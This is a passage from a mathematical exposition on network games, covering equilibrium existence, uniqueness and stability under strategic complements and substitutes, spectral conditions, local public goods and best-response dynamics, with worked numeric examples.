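The walk sum is finite when cρ < 1, where ρ is the *spectral radius* of G, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value. Each extra link multiplies the number of long walks by about ρ and the weight of each walk by c. For three students in a row, ρ is √2, so c must be below about 0.71. If the two students at the ends also become friends, ρ rises to 2 and c must be below ½. At c = ½, the students put in 3, 4 and 3 in equilibrium without that friendship, and there is no equilibrium with it.

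Below the threshold, simultaneous best responses converge from any starting point, as Golub explains, because each round multiplies deviations by cG and the powers of cG shrink to zero. At or above the threshold there is no equilibrium for them to reach. To prove this, suppose the network is *connected*, meaning that influence leads from every agent to every other, directly or through others. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, ρ is then itself an eigenvalue of G, and there is a vector v with only positive entries for which vᵀG = ρvᵀ. This is the *left Perron vector*. Multiplying the equilibrium condition by vᵀ gives

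vᵀx = vᵀa + cρvᵀx, or (1 − cρ)vᵀx = vᵀa.

The right-hand side is positive because every a_i is positive. Since x_i is at least a_i for every agent, vᵀx is positive too. The equation can therefore hold only if cρ is below 1.

The same proof works on a connected network if a single a_i is positive and the rest are zero. If every a_i is positive, the network need not be connected, because any non-negative matrix has a non-negative left eigenvector v for ρ, which makes vᵀa positive.

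The inverse of I − cG usually exists above the threshold as well, so computing (I − cG)⁻¹a without checking cρ can be misleading. For the three students with c = 1, the formula gives efforts of −3 for the middle student and −2 for each of the others. These numbers solve the linear equations, but the students cannot choose negative effort, and best responses starting from zero grow without limit.

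If every a_i is negative, no agent exerts effort when the others exert none, so zero effort by everyone is an equilibrium for any c. Strong complements can add another equilibrium. For example, two agents with a = −1 and c = 2 have equilibria at (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Parise and Ozdaglar give an example exactly at the threshold. N agents all affect each other, with K = −1/(N − 1) and a = 0, so each agent's best response is the average of the others' actions. Every outcome in which all agents choose the same non-negative action is an equilibrium. The lowest eigenvalue of this network is −1, and its magnitude times |K| is 1/(N − 1), which is less than 1 whenever N exceeds 2. The game therefore meets the lowest-eigenvalue condition that guarantees uniqueness under substitutes, but it has infinitely many equilibria.

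Just below the threshold, efforts are very large and their relative sizes depend almost entirely on the network. With c = 0.7, the middle student puts in 120 and the other two 85 each, a ratio close to √2. If only the student at the left end has any motivation of her own, with a = 1 for her and zero for the others, the three put in 25.5, 35 and 24.5, so it barely matters which end the motivation came from. Golub states the general result that as cρ approaches 1, relative efforts approach *eigenvector centrality*, in which each agent's score is proportional to the weighted sum of its neighbours' scores.

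Even when an equilibrium exists, agents put in less than would be best for the group. On a symmetric network, a planner who maximises the total payoff counts the benefit of each link to both sides and wants efforts that solve x = a + 2cGx. A finite optimum therefore exists only if cρ is below ½. Golub shows that the planner's total payoff can then exceed the equilibrium total by a factor of up to

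(1 − cρ)²/(1 − 2cρ).

This factor is 1.125 at cρ = ¼, as in the two-member project earlier, and 1.8 at cρ = 0.4. It grows without bound as cρ approaches ½.

### When effort has a ceiling

If each agent's action has a ceiling, as study time does at 24 hours a day, an equilibrium exists however large c is. Repeated best responses starting from zero rise to the lowest equilibrium, and those starting from the ceiling fall to the highest, like the lower and upper bounds in the proof by Milgrom and Roberts.

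*Strategic complementarity in games* credits Vives (1990) with a more general result. When all agents repeatedly best-respond at the same time, their actions rise to an equilibrium from any starting point where no one wants to do less, and fall to one from any starting point where no one wants to do more. The lowest and highest equilibria rise when something makes higher actions more attractive. Milgrom and Roberts add that if everyone gains from others' actions, the highest equilibrium is the best for every agent and the lowest is the worst.

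These results also hold when costs are not smooth or actions are indivisible, which makes them useful for technology adoption, where people often either adopt fully or not at all. Suppose two agents have a = 0.3 and c = 0.5, and each chooses either 0 or 1. Adopting costs ½ and brings a benefit of 0.3 if the other agent does not adopt and 0.8 if the other does, so (0, 0) and (1, 1) are both equilibria. If the agents could choose any amount between 0 and 1, both would choose 0.6. The spectral-radius condition holds here, since cρ = ½, but it does not guarantee uniqueness when actions are indivisible.

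If actions can vary continuously, capping them restores both the existence and the uniqueness of equilibrium. Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan (2012), in *Network Games under Strategic Complementarities*, proved that this always holds when best responses are linear. The 2014 journal version extends the result to all concave best responses, which rise more and more slowly as others do more, and to some that are not concave.

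The linear game with positive a has at most one equilibrium. Suppose x and y are two equilibria and some agent does less in x than in y. Let t be the smallest ratio x_i/y_i, which is below 1, and let i be an agent with that ratio. Every agent does at least t times as much in x as in y, so i gets at least t times as much encouragement from the others. Because i's own motivation a_i and its ceiling are the same in both equilibria, i must do more than ty_i in x, which contradicts the choice of t.

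The argument fails if a is zero or negative, or if actions can be negative. The earlier example with k = −2 and actions between −10 and 10 had equilibria at (−10, −10), (−1, −1) and (10, 10). If a rises from 1 to 1.5, the middle equilibrium falls to (−1.5, −1.5), although both agents now have more reason to act. Agents who were at −1 would instead move up, as their best responses go to −0.5, then 0.5, 2.5 and 6.5, and end at 10. *Strategic complementarity in games* cites a general result by Echenique (2002) that an equilibrium which moves continuously but fails to rise in such a case is unstable.

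A ceiling also changes how effort depends on the network. Suppose the three students in a row have c = 0.8, which is above the threshold, and a ceiling of 6. The middle student is at the ceiling and the other two put in 5.8 each. If a rises by 0.1 for the student at one end, she moves to 5.9, but the middle student stays at 6, so the student at the other end stays at 5.8. Belhaj and colleagues find in general that a shock may not spread through the whole network. In the working paper they also show that effort may stop following centrality when network effects are large, because a friend who is already at the ceiling would not put in more effort if she had more friends.

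The centrality formula still works for the agents below the ceiling if we count the encouragement from capped friends as part of a. Passacantando and Raciti (2021) derive a formula of this kind in *A note on Network Games with strategic complements and the Katz-Bonacich centrality*. They also prove that no agent does more in equilibrium than at the social optimum.

### Directed networks and the trend-setter

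Influence often runs more strongly in one direction than the other. Parise and Ozdaglar describe a network with a *trend-setter*, whose decision affects the others much more than anyone else's does. They report that the *spectral norm* of G, the largest factor by which G can lengthen a vector, is 1.7437. The largest row sum, the total influence on the most influenced agent, is 1.2. The equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique if c times either number is below 1. The spectral norm therefore guarantees uniqueness for c below 0.5735, and the row sum extends this to c below 0.8333.

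Neither limit is exact. A four-agent network reproduces both figures if the trend-setter affects each of the others with weight 1 and all other influences have weight 0.1. The spectral radius of that network is only about 0.657.

| Measure of the network | Value | Limit on c | What holds below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 1.744 | 0.573 | Strong monotonicity and the sign-blind test |
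| Largest row sum | 1.2 | 0.833 | The sign-blind test |
| Largest eigenvalue of (G + Gᵀ)/2 | 1.058 | 0.945 | Strong monotonicity (exact limit) |
| Spectral radius | 0.657 | 1.523 | One equilibrium for every a (exact limit) |

Parise and Ozdaglar attribute the limit of 0.5735 to Ballester and colleagues. But Ballester and colleagues' main theorem is about symmetric networks, for which the spectral norm equals the spectral radius. A remark after the theorem extends it to asymmetric networks using the spectral radius, which already gives the larger limit of 1.523.

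For complements, the spectral radius condition is exact because I − |K|G is the game matrix A itself, so the sign-blind test and the P-matrix condition are the same. If cρ is below 1, it is also below 1 for every subgroup of agents, because removing agents cannot raise ρ. Each subgroup's determinant is the product of the factors 1 − cλ over the eigenvalues λ of its network. The real factors are positive and the complex ones come in pairs with a positive product, so every determinant is positive and A is a P-matrix. If cρ is 1 or more, the left Perron vector argument rules out an equilibrium for positive a. With unequal weights, the exact condition is that the spectral radius of |K|G is below 1.

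The two norms give stricter conditions than necessary because they measure how much influence can grow in a single round. One extra unit of effort from the trend-setter can raise three other people's efforts by c each, but together those increases raise the trend-setter's own effort by only 0.3c² in the following round. Whether efforts explode depends on growth over many rounds, which ρ measures. The row sum becomes exact if each agent's gap is measured relative to its entry in the right Perron vector, the positive vector r with Gr = ρr. Each round of best responses then multiplies the largest relative gap by at most cρ.

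The norms remain useful in other games, because Parise and Ozdaglar's versions of both tests also cover nonlinear best responses.

At c = 1, both norm tests fail, but the four agents still have a single equilibrium and simultaneous best responses converge to it. With a = 1, the trend-setter's effort is 2.2 and each of the others' is 4. The trend-setter exerts the least effort because an agent's effort depends on the influence it receives. Golub measures the influence an agent exerts by its *keyness*, the rise in total effort when its own a_i increases by one unit. Keyness adds up the walks that lead to the agent, including the walk of length zero. The trend-setter's keyness is 7.6, compared with 2.2 for each of the others, so a programme with money to motivate only one agent should choose the trend-setter, despite its low effort.

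## Substitutes on a network

The middle of the three students in a row put in the most effort when efforts were complements, but the middle player does the least when efforts are substitutes of the same strength. Suppose three flats stand side by side and heat leaks through the walls, so that each unit of heating in one flat saves the flat next door δ units. Each tenant wants a total of 1. If δ = ½, the two outer tenants provide 1 each, and the middle tenant provides nothing because ½ arrives from each side.

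A *local public good* is one that an agent pays for and its neighbours share. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026) give heating as one example in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*. Here, all agents have K_i = δ and the network is symmetric. Unless stated otherwise, links have weight 1 and every a_i is 1, so agent i's best response is max(0, 1 − δz_i).

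As long as no one is at zero, an equilibrium solves x = 1 − δGx, where 1 stands for a list of ones. Repeated substitution gives the walk sum again, but with alternating signs:

x = 1 − δG1 + δ²G²1 − δ³G³1 + …

A tenant heats less when a neighbour heats more. When a neighbour's neighbour heats more, the neighbour cuts back, so the tenant heats more. For the middle tenant, the sum is 1 − 2(½) + 2(¼) − 4(⅛) + … = 0.

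### A potential with one peak

Bramoullé and colleagues find the equilibria with the potential

φ(x) = xᵀ1 − ½xᵀ(I + δG)x.

This is the earlier potential U with its sign reversed, so agents now climb φ.

To see how φ curves, move from x a distance t in some direction w. The potential becomes

φ(x + tw) = φ(x) + t(slope of φ at x along w) − ½t²wᵀ(I + δG)w.

The function φ is strictly concave exactly when wᵀ(I + δG)w is positive for every non-zero w, that is, when all eigenvalues of I + δG are positive. The smallest of these is 1 + δλ_min, where λ_min is the lowest eigenvalue of G. Since G has a zero diagonal, its eigenvalues sum to zero, so λ_min is negative on any network with a link. The condition for strict concavity is therefore |λ_min| < 1/δ.

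The equilibrium is then unique. Suppose there were two. Along the line from the first to the second, φ would start out level or falling, because no agent gains from a small move, and then keep falling, so φ would be lower at the second equilibrium. The same argument in the other direction would make φ lower at the first, which is a contradiction.

For four agents in a line, λ_min is −1.618 and the threshold for δ is 0.618. Below the threshold, the two agents at the ends each choose 1/(1 + δ − δ²) and the two in the middle each choose (1 − δ) times that amount. With δ = 0.5, the actions are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Above the threshold, this equilibrium still exists, but there are also two others. In one, the first agent chooses 1, the second chooses 0, and the last two, who are linked, each choose 1/(1 + δ). The other is its mirror image. With δ = 0.8, the three equilibria are (0.86, 0.17, 0.17,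 0.86), (1, 0, 0.56, 0.56) and (0.56, 0.56, 0, 1).

### When the condition is also necessary

Past the threshold, φ curves upwards in at least one direction. A point where every agent is active then cannot maximize φ, because a small move in that direction or the opposite one would raise φ. The maximum of φ over non-negative actions exists and is an equilibrium, so at least one equilibrium has an inactive agent. If the network also has an equilibrium in which every agent is active, it has at least two equilibria.

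In a *regular* network, every agent has the same number of neighbours d. Everyone choosing 1/(1 + dδ) is then an equilibrium for any δ, so Bramoullé and colleagues conclude that this equilibrium is unique if and only if |λ_min| < 1/δ.

The condition is not necessary for uniqueness on a star, where one central agent is linked to all the others and they are not linked to each other. With three outer agents, λ_min is −√3 and the threshold is 0.577. But the centre already stops contributing at δ = 1/3, because it receives enough from the outer agents, who each choose 1. This remains the only equilibrium as long as δ is below 1. The threshold of 0.577 is based on curvature that involves the centre moving both up and down, but the centre is at zero and cannot go lower.

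This depends on the standalone levels being equal. Suppose δ = 0.7 and the centre's standalone level is 1.8 instead of 1. In one equilibrium, the outer agents choose 1 each, which gives the centre 2.1, more than its standalone level, so it chooses zero. In another, the centre chooses 1.8, which gives each outer agent 1.26, so they all choose zero. In a third, the centre chooses about 0.64 and the outer agents about 0.55 each. For uniqueness to hold under every list of standalone levels, the lowest-eigenvalue condition is both necessary and sufficient on any symmetric network, because it is equivalent there to A being a P-matrix.

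### Why two-sided networks amplify substitution

The following two networks each have six agents, and every agent has three neighbours. In the first, a *complete bipartite* network, the agents form two groups of three, and each agent is linked to everyone in the other group and no one in their own. The second, a prism, consists of two triangles with a link between each pair of matching corners. In both networks, everyone choosing 1/(1 + 3δ) is an equilibrium and the highest eigenvalue is 3. But the lowest eigenvalue is −3 for the bipartite network and −2 for the prism.

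Suppose δ = 0.4, and all agents on one side of the bipartite network raise their actions by e while those on the other side lower theirs by e. Each agent's three neighbours have then moved by a total of 3e in the opposite direction, so its best response is to move 0.4 × 3e = 1.2e from its original action. This is more than the e it has already moved, so the gap between the two sides grows until one side chooses 1 and the other chooses 0.

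In the prism, an agent's neighbours cannot all move in the opposite direction to the agent and also to one another. In the pattern that amplifies changes most, one agent in a triangle goes up, another goes down and the third stays put, while their counterparts in the other triangle do the opposite. If an agent goes up by e in this pattern, its neighbours change by −2e in total, so its best response changes by 0.8e and the deviation dies out.

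| Network | Highest eigenvalue | Lowest eigenvalue | Limit on the weight, complements | Limit on the weight, substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four | 1.618 | −1.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Star of four | 1.732 | −1.732 | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Complete bipartite, six agents | 3 | −3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Prism, six agents | 3 | −2 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Complete, six agents | 5 | −1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The limits are the same for both signs in the first three rows because those networks are bipartite, meaning that every link runs between two sides. Recording the actions of one side with a minus sign turns a game of substitutes on such a network into one of complements, just as it did for two agents, but this is impossible if the network contains a triangle.

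More generally, the lowest eigenvalue is the smallest value of wᵀGw over all w of length one. A link between two agents who move in the same direction adds to this sum, and a link between two who move in opposite directions subtracts from it. Bramoullé and colleagues therefore split the agents by their signs in the lowest eigenvector. Removing links within either group, or adding links between the groups, can only keep |λ_min| the same or increase it. In the prism, seven links run between the groups and two within them. Cutting one of those two raises |λ_min| from 2 to 2.22, although the network now has fewer links. For any division of n agents into two groups,

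|λ_min| ≥ (2/n)(links between the groups − links within them).

This gives 5/3 for the prism and exactly 3 for the bipartite network.

The number of links is therefore a poor guide to |λ_min|. If 19 agents stand in a circle, each linked to its two nearest neighbours, |λ_min| is just below 2. As links to the next nearest agents are added, it reaches a maximum of about 4 when each agent is linked to its 14 nearest, then falls to 1 when all are linked to each other.

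Bramoullé and colleagues apply this to research by firms that learn from one another. Two regions have four firms each, and the firms in each region form a ring. Adding four links between the regions, one for each firm, gives |λ_min| = 3. If two of the four new links instead join firms within a region, |λ_min| is only 2.24. For δ = 0.4, all eight firms in this second network do some research, at 0.45 each. In the first network, the stable outcome is concentrated: four firms choose 1, and the other four choose 0 and rely on them.

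### Who stops contributing

An equilibrium is *stable* if play returns to it after any small disturbance when agents continuously adjust toward their best responses. Each adjustment raises φ, so the stable equilibria are the strict local peaks of φ. An inactive agent is *strictly inactive* if δz_i > 1. Such an agent receives more than it needs, so it stays at zero after a small disturbance. For all but finitely many values of δ, every inactive agent is strictly inactive, and we can then ignore the inactive agents when checking for a peak.

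The earlier test therefore applies to G_S, the network restricted to the set S of active agents. Bramoullé and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is stable if and only if |λ_min(G_S)| < 1/δ. On the line with δ = 0.8, the equilibrium with all four agents active is unstable because |λ_min(G_S)| = 1.618, which exceeds 1/δ = 1.25. In each of the two lopsided equilibria, the active agents form a linked pair and an isolated agent. The lowest eigenvalue of this network is −1, so both equilibria are stable.

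Every stable equilibrium therefore has an inactive agent when |λ_min(G)| > 1/δ. Identical agents in identical positions can then choose very different actions, and an analysis that considers only symmetric equilibria will miss every stable one. Stability is possible here because actions cannot fall below zero. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015) point out in *Games Played on Networks* that if actions can take any value and the network effects are too strong, the only equilibrium is unstable.

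The floor at zero also matters for measuring peer effects, which researchers often estimate by solving the linear equations without it. On a four-player star with δ = 0.5, those equations give an action of −2 for the centre and 2 for each of the other players. In equilibrium, the centre plays 0 and the others play 1.

In another example from Bramoullé and colleagues, harsher punishment for crime pushes six people, split into two separate groups of three friends, past the threshold. Everyone's crime reduces the returns to everyone else's, but friends also lower each other's cost of crime, so a friend's crime is a weaker substitute than a stranger's. When the cost parameter is 0.75, all six commit crime at a level of 0.041. Raising the parameter to 0.875, which represents harsher punishment, makes help from friends more valuable and so weakens substitution within the groups but not between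 them. The lowest eigenvalue of the matrix of weights moves from −0.95 to −1.025, and the equal outcome becomes unstable. In the stable equilibria, one group commits no crime and each member of the other commits slightly more than before, at 0.042. Total crime falls by almost half.

### All or nothing

When δ = 1, a neighbour's contribution perfectly replaces one's own. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) found in *Public goods in networks* that every network then has an equilibrium in which some agents contribute and the rest free ride. In many networks, all equilibria are like this.

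In an all-or-nothing equilibrium, each contributor chooses 1 and everyone else chooses 0. No two contributors can be linked, because either would then cut back. Every free rider must be linked to at least one contributor, or it would contribute too. Graph theorists call such a set of contributors a *maximal independent set*. One can construct such a set by starting with any agent and repeatedly adding an agent who has no link to those already chosen, until no such agent remains.

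On a star, either the centre contributes alone or all the outer agents do. If the centre contributes, one unit of effort serves everyone. Bramoullé and Kranton found that such specialisation can benefit society when the contributors together are linked to many agents. But a new link can reduce welfare. Suppose two stars have three outer agents each, and both centres contribute. If the centres link, they can no longer both choose 1. One centre may stop, and its three outer agents then have to contribute 1 each. Total effort rises from 2 to 4, but only the centre that stopped receives more than before.

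On many networks, equilibria with no partial contributions exist only at δ = 1. On the line of four, two agents share the work for any δ between 0.618 and 1. Misiak and Dziubiński prove that for every δ in that range, the active agents in a stable equilibrium form separate *cliques*, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. For δ above 0.707, this follows directly from the stability test. Any connected group that is not a clique contains three agents in a row whose outer two are not linked to each other. The lowest eigenvalue for those three is −√2, and adding the rest of the group cannot raise it.

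### Equilibria without an order

Under complements, there is a lowest and a highest equilibrium. Two different equilibria x and y under substitutes cannot be ordered, because some agents do more in x and others do more in y. Suppose instead that every agent did at least as much in y as in x. Each agent would then receive at least as much from its neighbours in y, so its best response would be no higher in y than in x. Equilibrium actions are best responses, so no agent would do more in y, and the two equilibria would be the same.

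This also makes the effect of a change hard to predict. A new link lowers the efforts of the two agents it joins, which raises their other neighbours' efforts, which lowers the next ones. Bramoullé and colleagues nevertheless show that adding a link or increasing δ cannot raise the highest equilibrium total effort. At any equilibrium, each agent has either x_i = 0 or 1 − x_i − δz_i = 0, so x_i(1 − x_i − δz_i) is zero. Summing these terms over all agents shows that φ equals half of total effort, so the equilibrium with the highest total is the one that maximises φ. A new link or a larger δ cannot raise φ at any list of non-negative actions, so it cannot raise the maximum either. With δ = 0.4, joining the two ends of the line of four lowers the total from 2.58 to 2.22. Individual efforts and the lowest equilibrium total can rise or fall.

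A subsidy can lower total contributions. Bervoets and Makihara show in *Public Goods in Networks* that this can happen when agents are otherwise identical and the needs of a strictly inactive agent are raised. Take the star of four with δ = 0.5, where the centre chooses zero and the total is 3. Raising the centre's standalone level has no effect until it reaches 1.5. At 1.8 the centre chooses 1.2, but each outer agent cuts back from 1 to 0.4, so the total falls to 2.4.

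Transfers among people who already contribute follow a similar logic. *On the private provision of public goods on networks*, a 2015 article by Nizar Allouch, studies them in a model where agents divide their income between private consumption and a local public good. According to Bervoets and Makihara, Allouch shows that when the equilibrium is unique, a transfer raises total contributions if and only if the recipient is more central than the giver on a weighted version of Bonacich's measure. In the linear game on the line of four with δ = 0.5, one more unit of standalone level raises the total by 0.8 if it goes to an agent at the end and by 0.4 if it goes to one in the middle. The increase is smaller in the middle because that agent's extra effort crowds out the efforts of two neighbours instead of one. Moving 0.1 of standalone level from a middle agent to an end agent therefore raises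 the total by 0.04.

### Why it is hard to find them all

Once we know which agents are active, finding their actions is easy. For each possible set S of active agents, we solve (I + δG_S)x_S = 1, then check that no action is negative and that δ∑_{j∈S} g_ij x_j ≥ 1 for every agent i outside S. The difficulty is that n agents have 2ⁿ possible sets, which is more than a billion for n = 30. A better method could skip many of these sets, but the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with n, so in the worst case just listing the equilibria takes exponential time.

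Misiak and Dziubiński count the stable equilibria on lines when δ is between 0.618 and 1. Active agents appear alone or in adjacent pairs. One inactive agent separates each of these blocks from the next, and two pairs are never consecutive blocks. If e_n is the number of equilibria for n agents, then e_n = e_{n−2} + e_{n−5}, because the line starts either with a single active agent and an inactive one, or with an active pair, an inactive agent, a single active agent and another inactive one. The number of equilibria grows by about 24% with each added agent. There are 45 stable equilibria for 20 agents and about a billion for 100.

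Finding one equilibrium is much easier than finding the best one. In the *best-shot* game, each agent contributes either fully or not at all, and has no reason to contribute if a neighbour does. *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* reports that repeated best responses reach an equilibrium in polynomial time, but not necessarily the one with the highest welfare. In the continuous game with δ = 1, the highest equilibrium total is the size of the largest independent set, which is NP-hard to compute.

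### Settling somewhere on a continuum

When δ = 1, equilibria often form continuous families. On the line of four, (1, 0, α, 1 − α) is an equilibrium for any α between 0 and 1, because the last two agents can split one unit in any way. The mirror images are also equilibria, and the two families meet at (1, 0, 0, 1). No single equilibrium on this line is stable. For example, suppose the third and fourth agents are each at ½ and the third cuts back by 0.1. Under continuous adjustment, each makes up half of the shortfall, so they end at 0.45 and 0.55 instead of returning to ½ each.

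Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, therefore ask whether a connected family of equilibria attracts nearby actions. Such families are common, occurring in at least two thirds of all networks with four agents and at least 99.5% of those with ten. A network has one if two of its maximal independent sets have the same size and differ in a single member, because the two agents who each belong to only one of the sets must be linked and can divide one unit between them.

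Bervoets and Faure test a family by looking only at its all-or-nothing equilibria. A free rider linked to just one contributor is that contributor's dependant. The family attracts if it contains at least one all-or-nothing equilibrium and, in each of those, every contributor forms a clique with its dependants. The links between dependants matter. Suppose the centre of a star with three outer agents contributes alone and then cuts back by e. Each outer agent wants to add e, which gives the centre 3e in total, so the centre cuts back further until the outer agents make all the contributions. If the dependants were also linked to one another, they would share the shortfall and the process would stop.

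By this test, every network has at least one family that attracts, because any family containing a largest independent set does. If a contributor in that set had two dependants who were not linked to each other, replacing the contributor with both of them would produce a larger independent set.

Agents who reach such a family could still drift along it forever. *Convergence in games with continua of equilibria* (Bervoets and Faure, 2020) introduces a technique for determining whether they do, and illustrates it with the local public good game. In this game, agents who continuously adjust toward their best responses always settle on a single equilibrium. The same families attract agents who move one at a time in random order. When all agents move at once, a family can lose its attraction if they cover too much of the distance to their best responses and overshoot. With three mutual neighbours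 and δ = 1, each step must cover less than two thirds of that distance to avoid this.

### How long random-order play takes

Misiak and Dziubiński study how quickly agents converge when a single agent, drawn at random with equal probabilities, switches to its best response at each step. They assume equal standalone levels, links that either exist or do not, and a common δ between 0 and 1. Suppose the agents start close enough to an equilibrium with active set S, in which all inactive agents are strictly inactive. If |λ_min(G_S)| < 1/δ, they converge to it with probability one, and in the long run the distance shrinks at least as fast as if each step multiplied it by

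1 − (1 + δλ_min(G_S))/n.

Over a round of n steps, this is a factor of about e^−(1 + δλ_min(G_S)) when n is large. Convergence is therefore very slow when δ is just below the threshold, and the equilibrium is unstable when δ is at or above it. With two agents, the distance shrinks by a factor of δ each time the turn passes from one to the other, which happens once per round on average. At δ = 0.99, reducing the distance to a tenth takes about 230 rounds.

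The bound depends on the agents who are active at the equilibrium, so the eigenvalues of the whole network can be misleading. A star of five agents has the same eigenvalues as a ring of four plus one isolated agent, the lowest of which is −2. In Misiak and Dziubiński's simulations, play slows sharply near δ = ½ on the ring but not on the star, because its centre has already stopped contributing at δ = ¼.

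The bound also applies only near the equilibrium, and getting there can take much longer. With five agents in a line and δ = 0.99, the only equilibrium is (1, 0, 1, 0, 1). If the middle agent is at zero and the agents on either side of it form two active pairs, each pair slowly approaches an even split, with both agents at 0.5025. At that split the middle agent would receive 0.995, slightly less than the 1 it needs to stay at zero. But while the pairs are still converging, its neighbours may both be above 0.5025, which can keep it at zero for many rounds. It becomes active only when the pairs have almost settled, and most of the agents then change their actions completely. About 21% of 10,000 simulations converged slowly for this reason.

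Misiak and Dziubiński call such a late change a *reshuffle*, and they build networks in which each reshuffle sets off the next. For any δ between 0.618 and 1 and any length of time, there is a network whose set of active agents takes longer than that, on average, to settle. A simulation that stops when actions barely change can therefore return the wrong equilibrium.

In simulations on random networks, play converges quickly when δ is below 1/|λ_min(G)|. Between that threshold and 0.618, the set of active agents often changes many times before it settles. In one run with δ = 0.35 on a network of 100 agents with five neighbours each, most agents were close to their final actions after about 100 rounds, but the set of active agents last changed after about 300.

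## Substitutes with unequal weights

The tenants in the heating example all reacted equally to heat from next door. In a real building, one unit of a neighbour's heating might save one tenant 0.9 units and another only 0.1. The weights K_i are then unequal, even if the network is symmetric. Bramoullé and colleagues mention that weights can also be unequal when agents respond to the average of their neighbours' actions instead of the sum. An agent with d neighbours then has a weight proportional to 1/d, so weights differ when some agents have more neighbours than others.

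Unequal weights can make a game of substitutes non-monotone while leaving it with a single equilibrium. Below, G is symmetric and all weights are positive unless stated otherwise.

### The step that needs equal weights

Parise and Ozdaglar prove that a game of substitutes is strongly monotone if G is symmetric, every agent has the same weight k, and k|λ_min| < 1. In the linear game, this follows from the earlier curvature argument for the potential φ. For any change w in the agents' actions, wᵀAw equals wᵀw + k wᵀGw, and wᵀGw is at least λ_min wᵀw.

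With unequal weights, k wᵀGw becomes wᵀKGw, which is the sum of K_iw_i(Gw)_i over all agents. The lowest eigenvalue limits how negative the unweighted sum of w_i(Gw)_i can be, but not the weighted sum when the most negative terms have the largest weights.

If all the weights equal k, KG is symmetric and its eigenvalues are k times those of G. If the weights differ, the (i, j) entry of KG is K_iG_ij and the (j, i) entry is K_jG_ij. Strong monotonicity depends on the symmetric part of A, which replaces both entries with their average, ½(K_i + K_j)G_ij.

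For two agents with a link of weight 1, the average of the two weights must therefore be below 1. The earlier game with p = 3 and q = 0.2 fails this condition, although it passes the sign-blind test. Passing that test therefore does not imply strong monotonicity, as a six-agent example in Parise and Ozdaglar also shows. *Multi-Scale Games* (Jin, Vorobeychik and Liu, 2021) mistakenly states the implication as part of a known theorem, but the rest of the theorem, on uniqueness and convergence, does not depend on it.

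With unequal weights, the lowest-eigenvalue condition is that the largest weight times |λ_min| is below 1. The two-agent game does not meet this condition. When two agents do meet it, both weights are below 1, so their average is also below 1 and the game is monotone. A game that meets the condition but is not monotone therefore needs more than two agents.

### Ten agents, one of them sensitive

Parise and Ozdaglar use ten agents who all affect each other equally. Nine have weight 0.1 and the tenth has weight 0.9. The lowest eigenvalue of this network is −1. The largest weight times the absolute value of that eigenvalue is 0.9, which is below 1, so the condition holds.

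The symmetric part of A has ones on the diagonal. Its other entries are 0.1 between any two of the nine and ½(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 between the tenth agent and each of the nine. Two kinds of change cover all the possibilities:

- The nine agents' changes sum to zero and the tenth does not move. The symmetric part multiplies any such change by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which gives eight eigenvalues of 0.9.
- The nine all move by the same amount, u/3, and the tenth moves by v. Dividing by 3 makes u the length of the nine agents' combined change. On the pair (u, v), the symmetric part acts as the matrix with rows (1.8, 1.5) and (1.5, 1). The 1.8 is 1 + 8 × 0.1, and the 1.5 is 3 × 0.5.

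The small matrix has determinant 1.8 − 2.25 = −0.45, so one eigenvalue is negative and the game is not monotone. The eigenvalues are about 2.95 and −0.15.

A specific change in actions shows that the game is not monotone. Suppose the tenth agent raises its action by 1 and each of the other nine lowers its action by ¼. The marginal cost of each of the nine falls by 0.35, and the product of this change and the agent's change in action is (−0.35)(−¼) = 0.0875. The nine products add up to about 0.79. The tenth agent's marginal cost rises by 1 because of its own action and falls by 0.9 × 9/4 = 2.025 because of the others' actions, so its product is −1.025. The total over all ten agents is about −0.24, but monotonicity requires it to be nonnegative.

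The tenth agent reacts strongly to the sum of nine small changes, while the nine barely react to its one large change. If the tenth agent's weight is h instead of 0.9, the determinant of the small matrix is

1.8 − (9/4)(0.1 + h)²,

which reaches zero when 0.1 + h = √0.8, or h ≈ 0.794. The game is strongly monotone below this value and not above it.

Whether monotonicity fails also depends on the number of small agents. With h = 0.9, it fails only if there are at least seven agents of weight 0.1. With 99 of them, it already fails at h ≈ 0.56, and this threshold approaches 0.53 in the continuum limit.

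Melo's *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (2018) relates the uniqueness of equilibrium to the lowest eigenvalue, the concavity of payoffs and the strength of the interaction, without assuming particular payoff functions. According to Parise and Ozdaglar, Melo's analysis focuses on strong monotonicity. Their example shows that the lowest-eigenvalue condition does not guarantee strong monotonicity, even on a symmetric network with one action per agent.

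### Dividing by the weights

The ten-agent game still has only one equilibrium. To see why, divide each agent's cost by its own weight. This does not change what any agent wants to do, because minimising J_i/K_i is the same as minimising J_i. But it turns the game matrix into

K⁻¹A = K⁻¹ + G,

which is symmetric. In the example it has 10 in the first nine diagonal places, 1.11 in the last, and 1 everywhere else. Its smallest eigenvalue cannot be below 1.11 − 1 = 0.11, and is in fact about 0.59. In general, the smallest eigenvalue of K⁻¹ + G is at least 1/K_max − |λ_min|, which is positive whenever the lowest-eigenvalue condition holds.

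It follows that A is a P-matrix. For any non-zero w, the sum of w_i(Aw)_i/K_i over all agents equals wᵀ(K⁻¹ + G)w, which is positive, so at least one agent has w_i(Aw)_i > 0. In the change considered above, the nine agents' products now add up to 7.9 and the tenth agent's is −1.1.

When a = 1 for everyone, the nine agents each choose 5/9 in equilibrium and the tenth chooses zero. For each of the nine, the others' actions sum to 8 × 5/9 = 40/9, so the best response is 1 − 0.1 × 40/9 = 5/9. For the tenth agent, the others' actions sum to 5. It would like to choose 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so it stays at zero.

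Bramoullé and colleagues had used the same division to extend their results to unequal weights. The rescaled game has a potential,

V(x) = ½xᵀ(K⁻¹ + G)x − Σ_i a_ix_i/K_i,

although the original costs have none. V is called a *weighted potential* of the original game, because a change in one agent's action changes V by 1/K_i times the change in that agent's cost.

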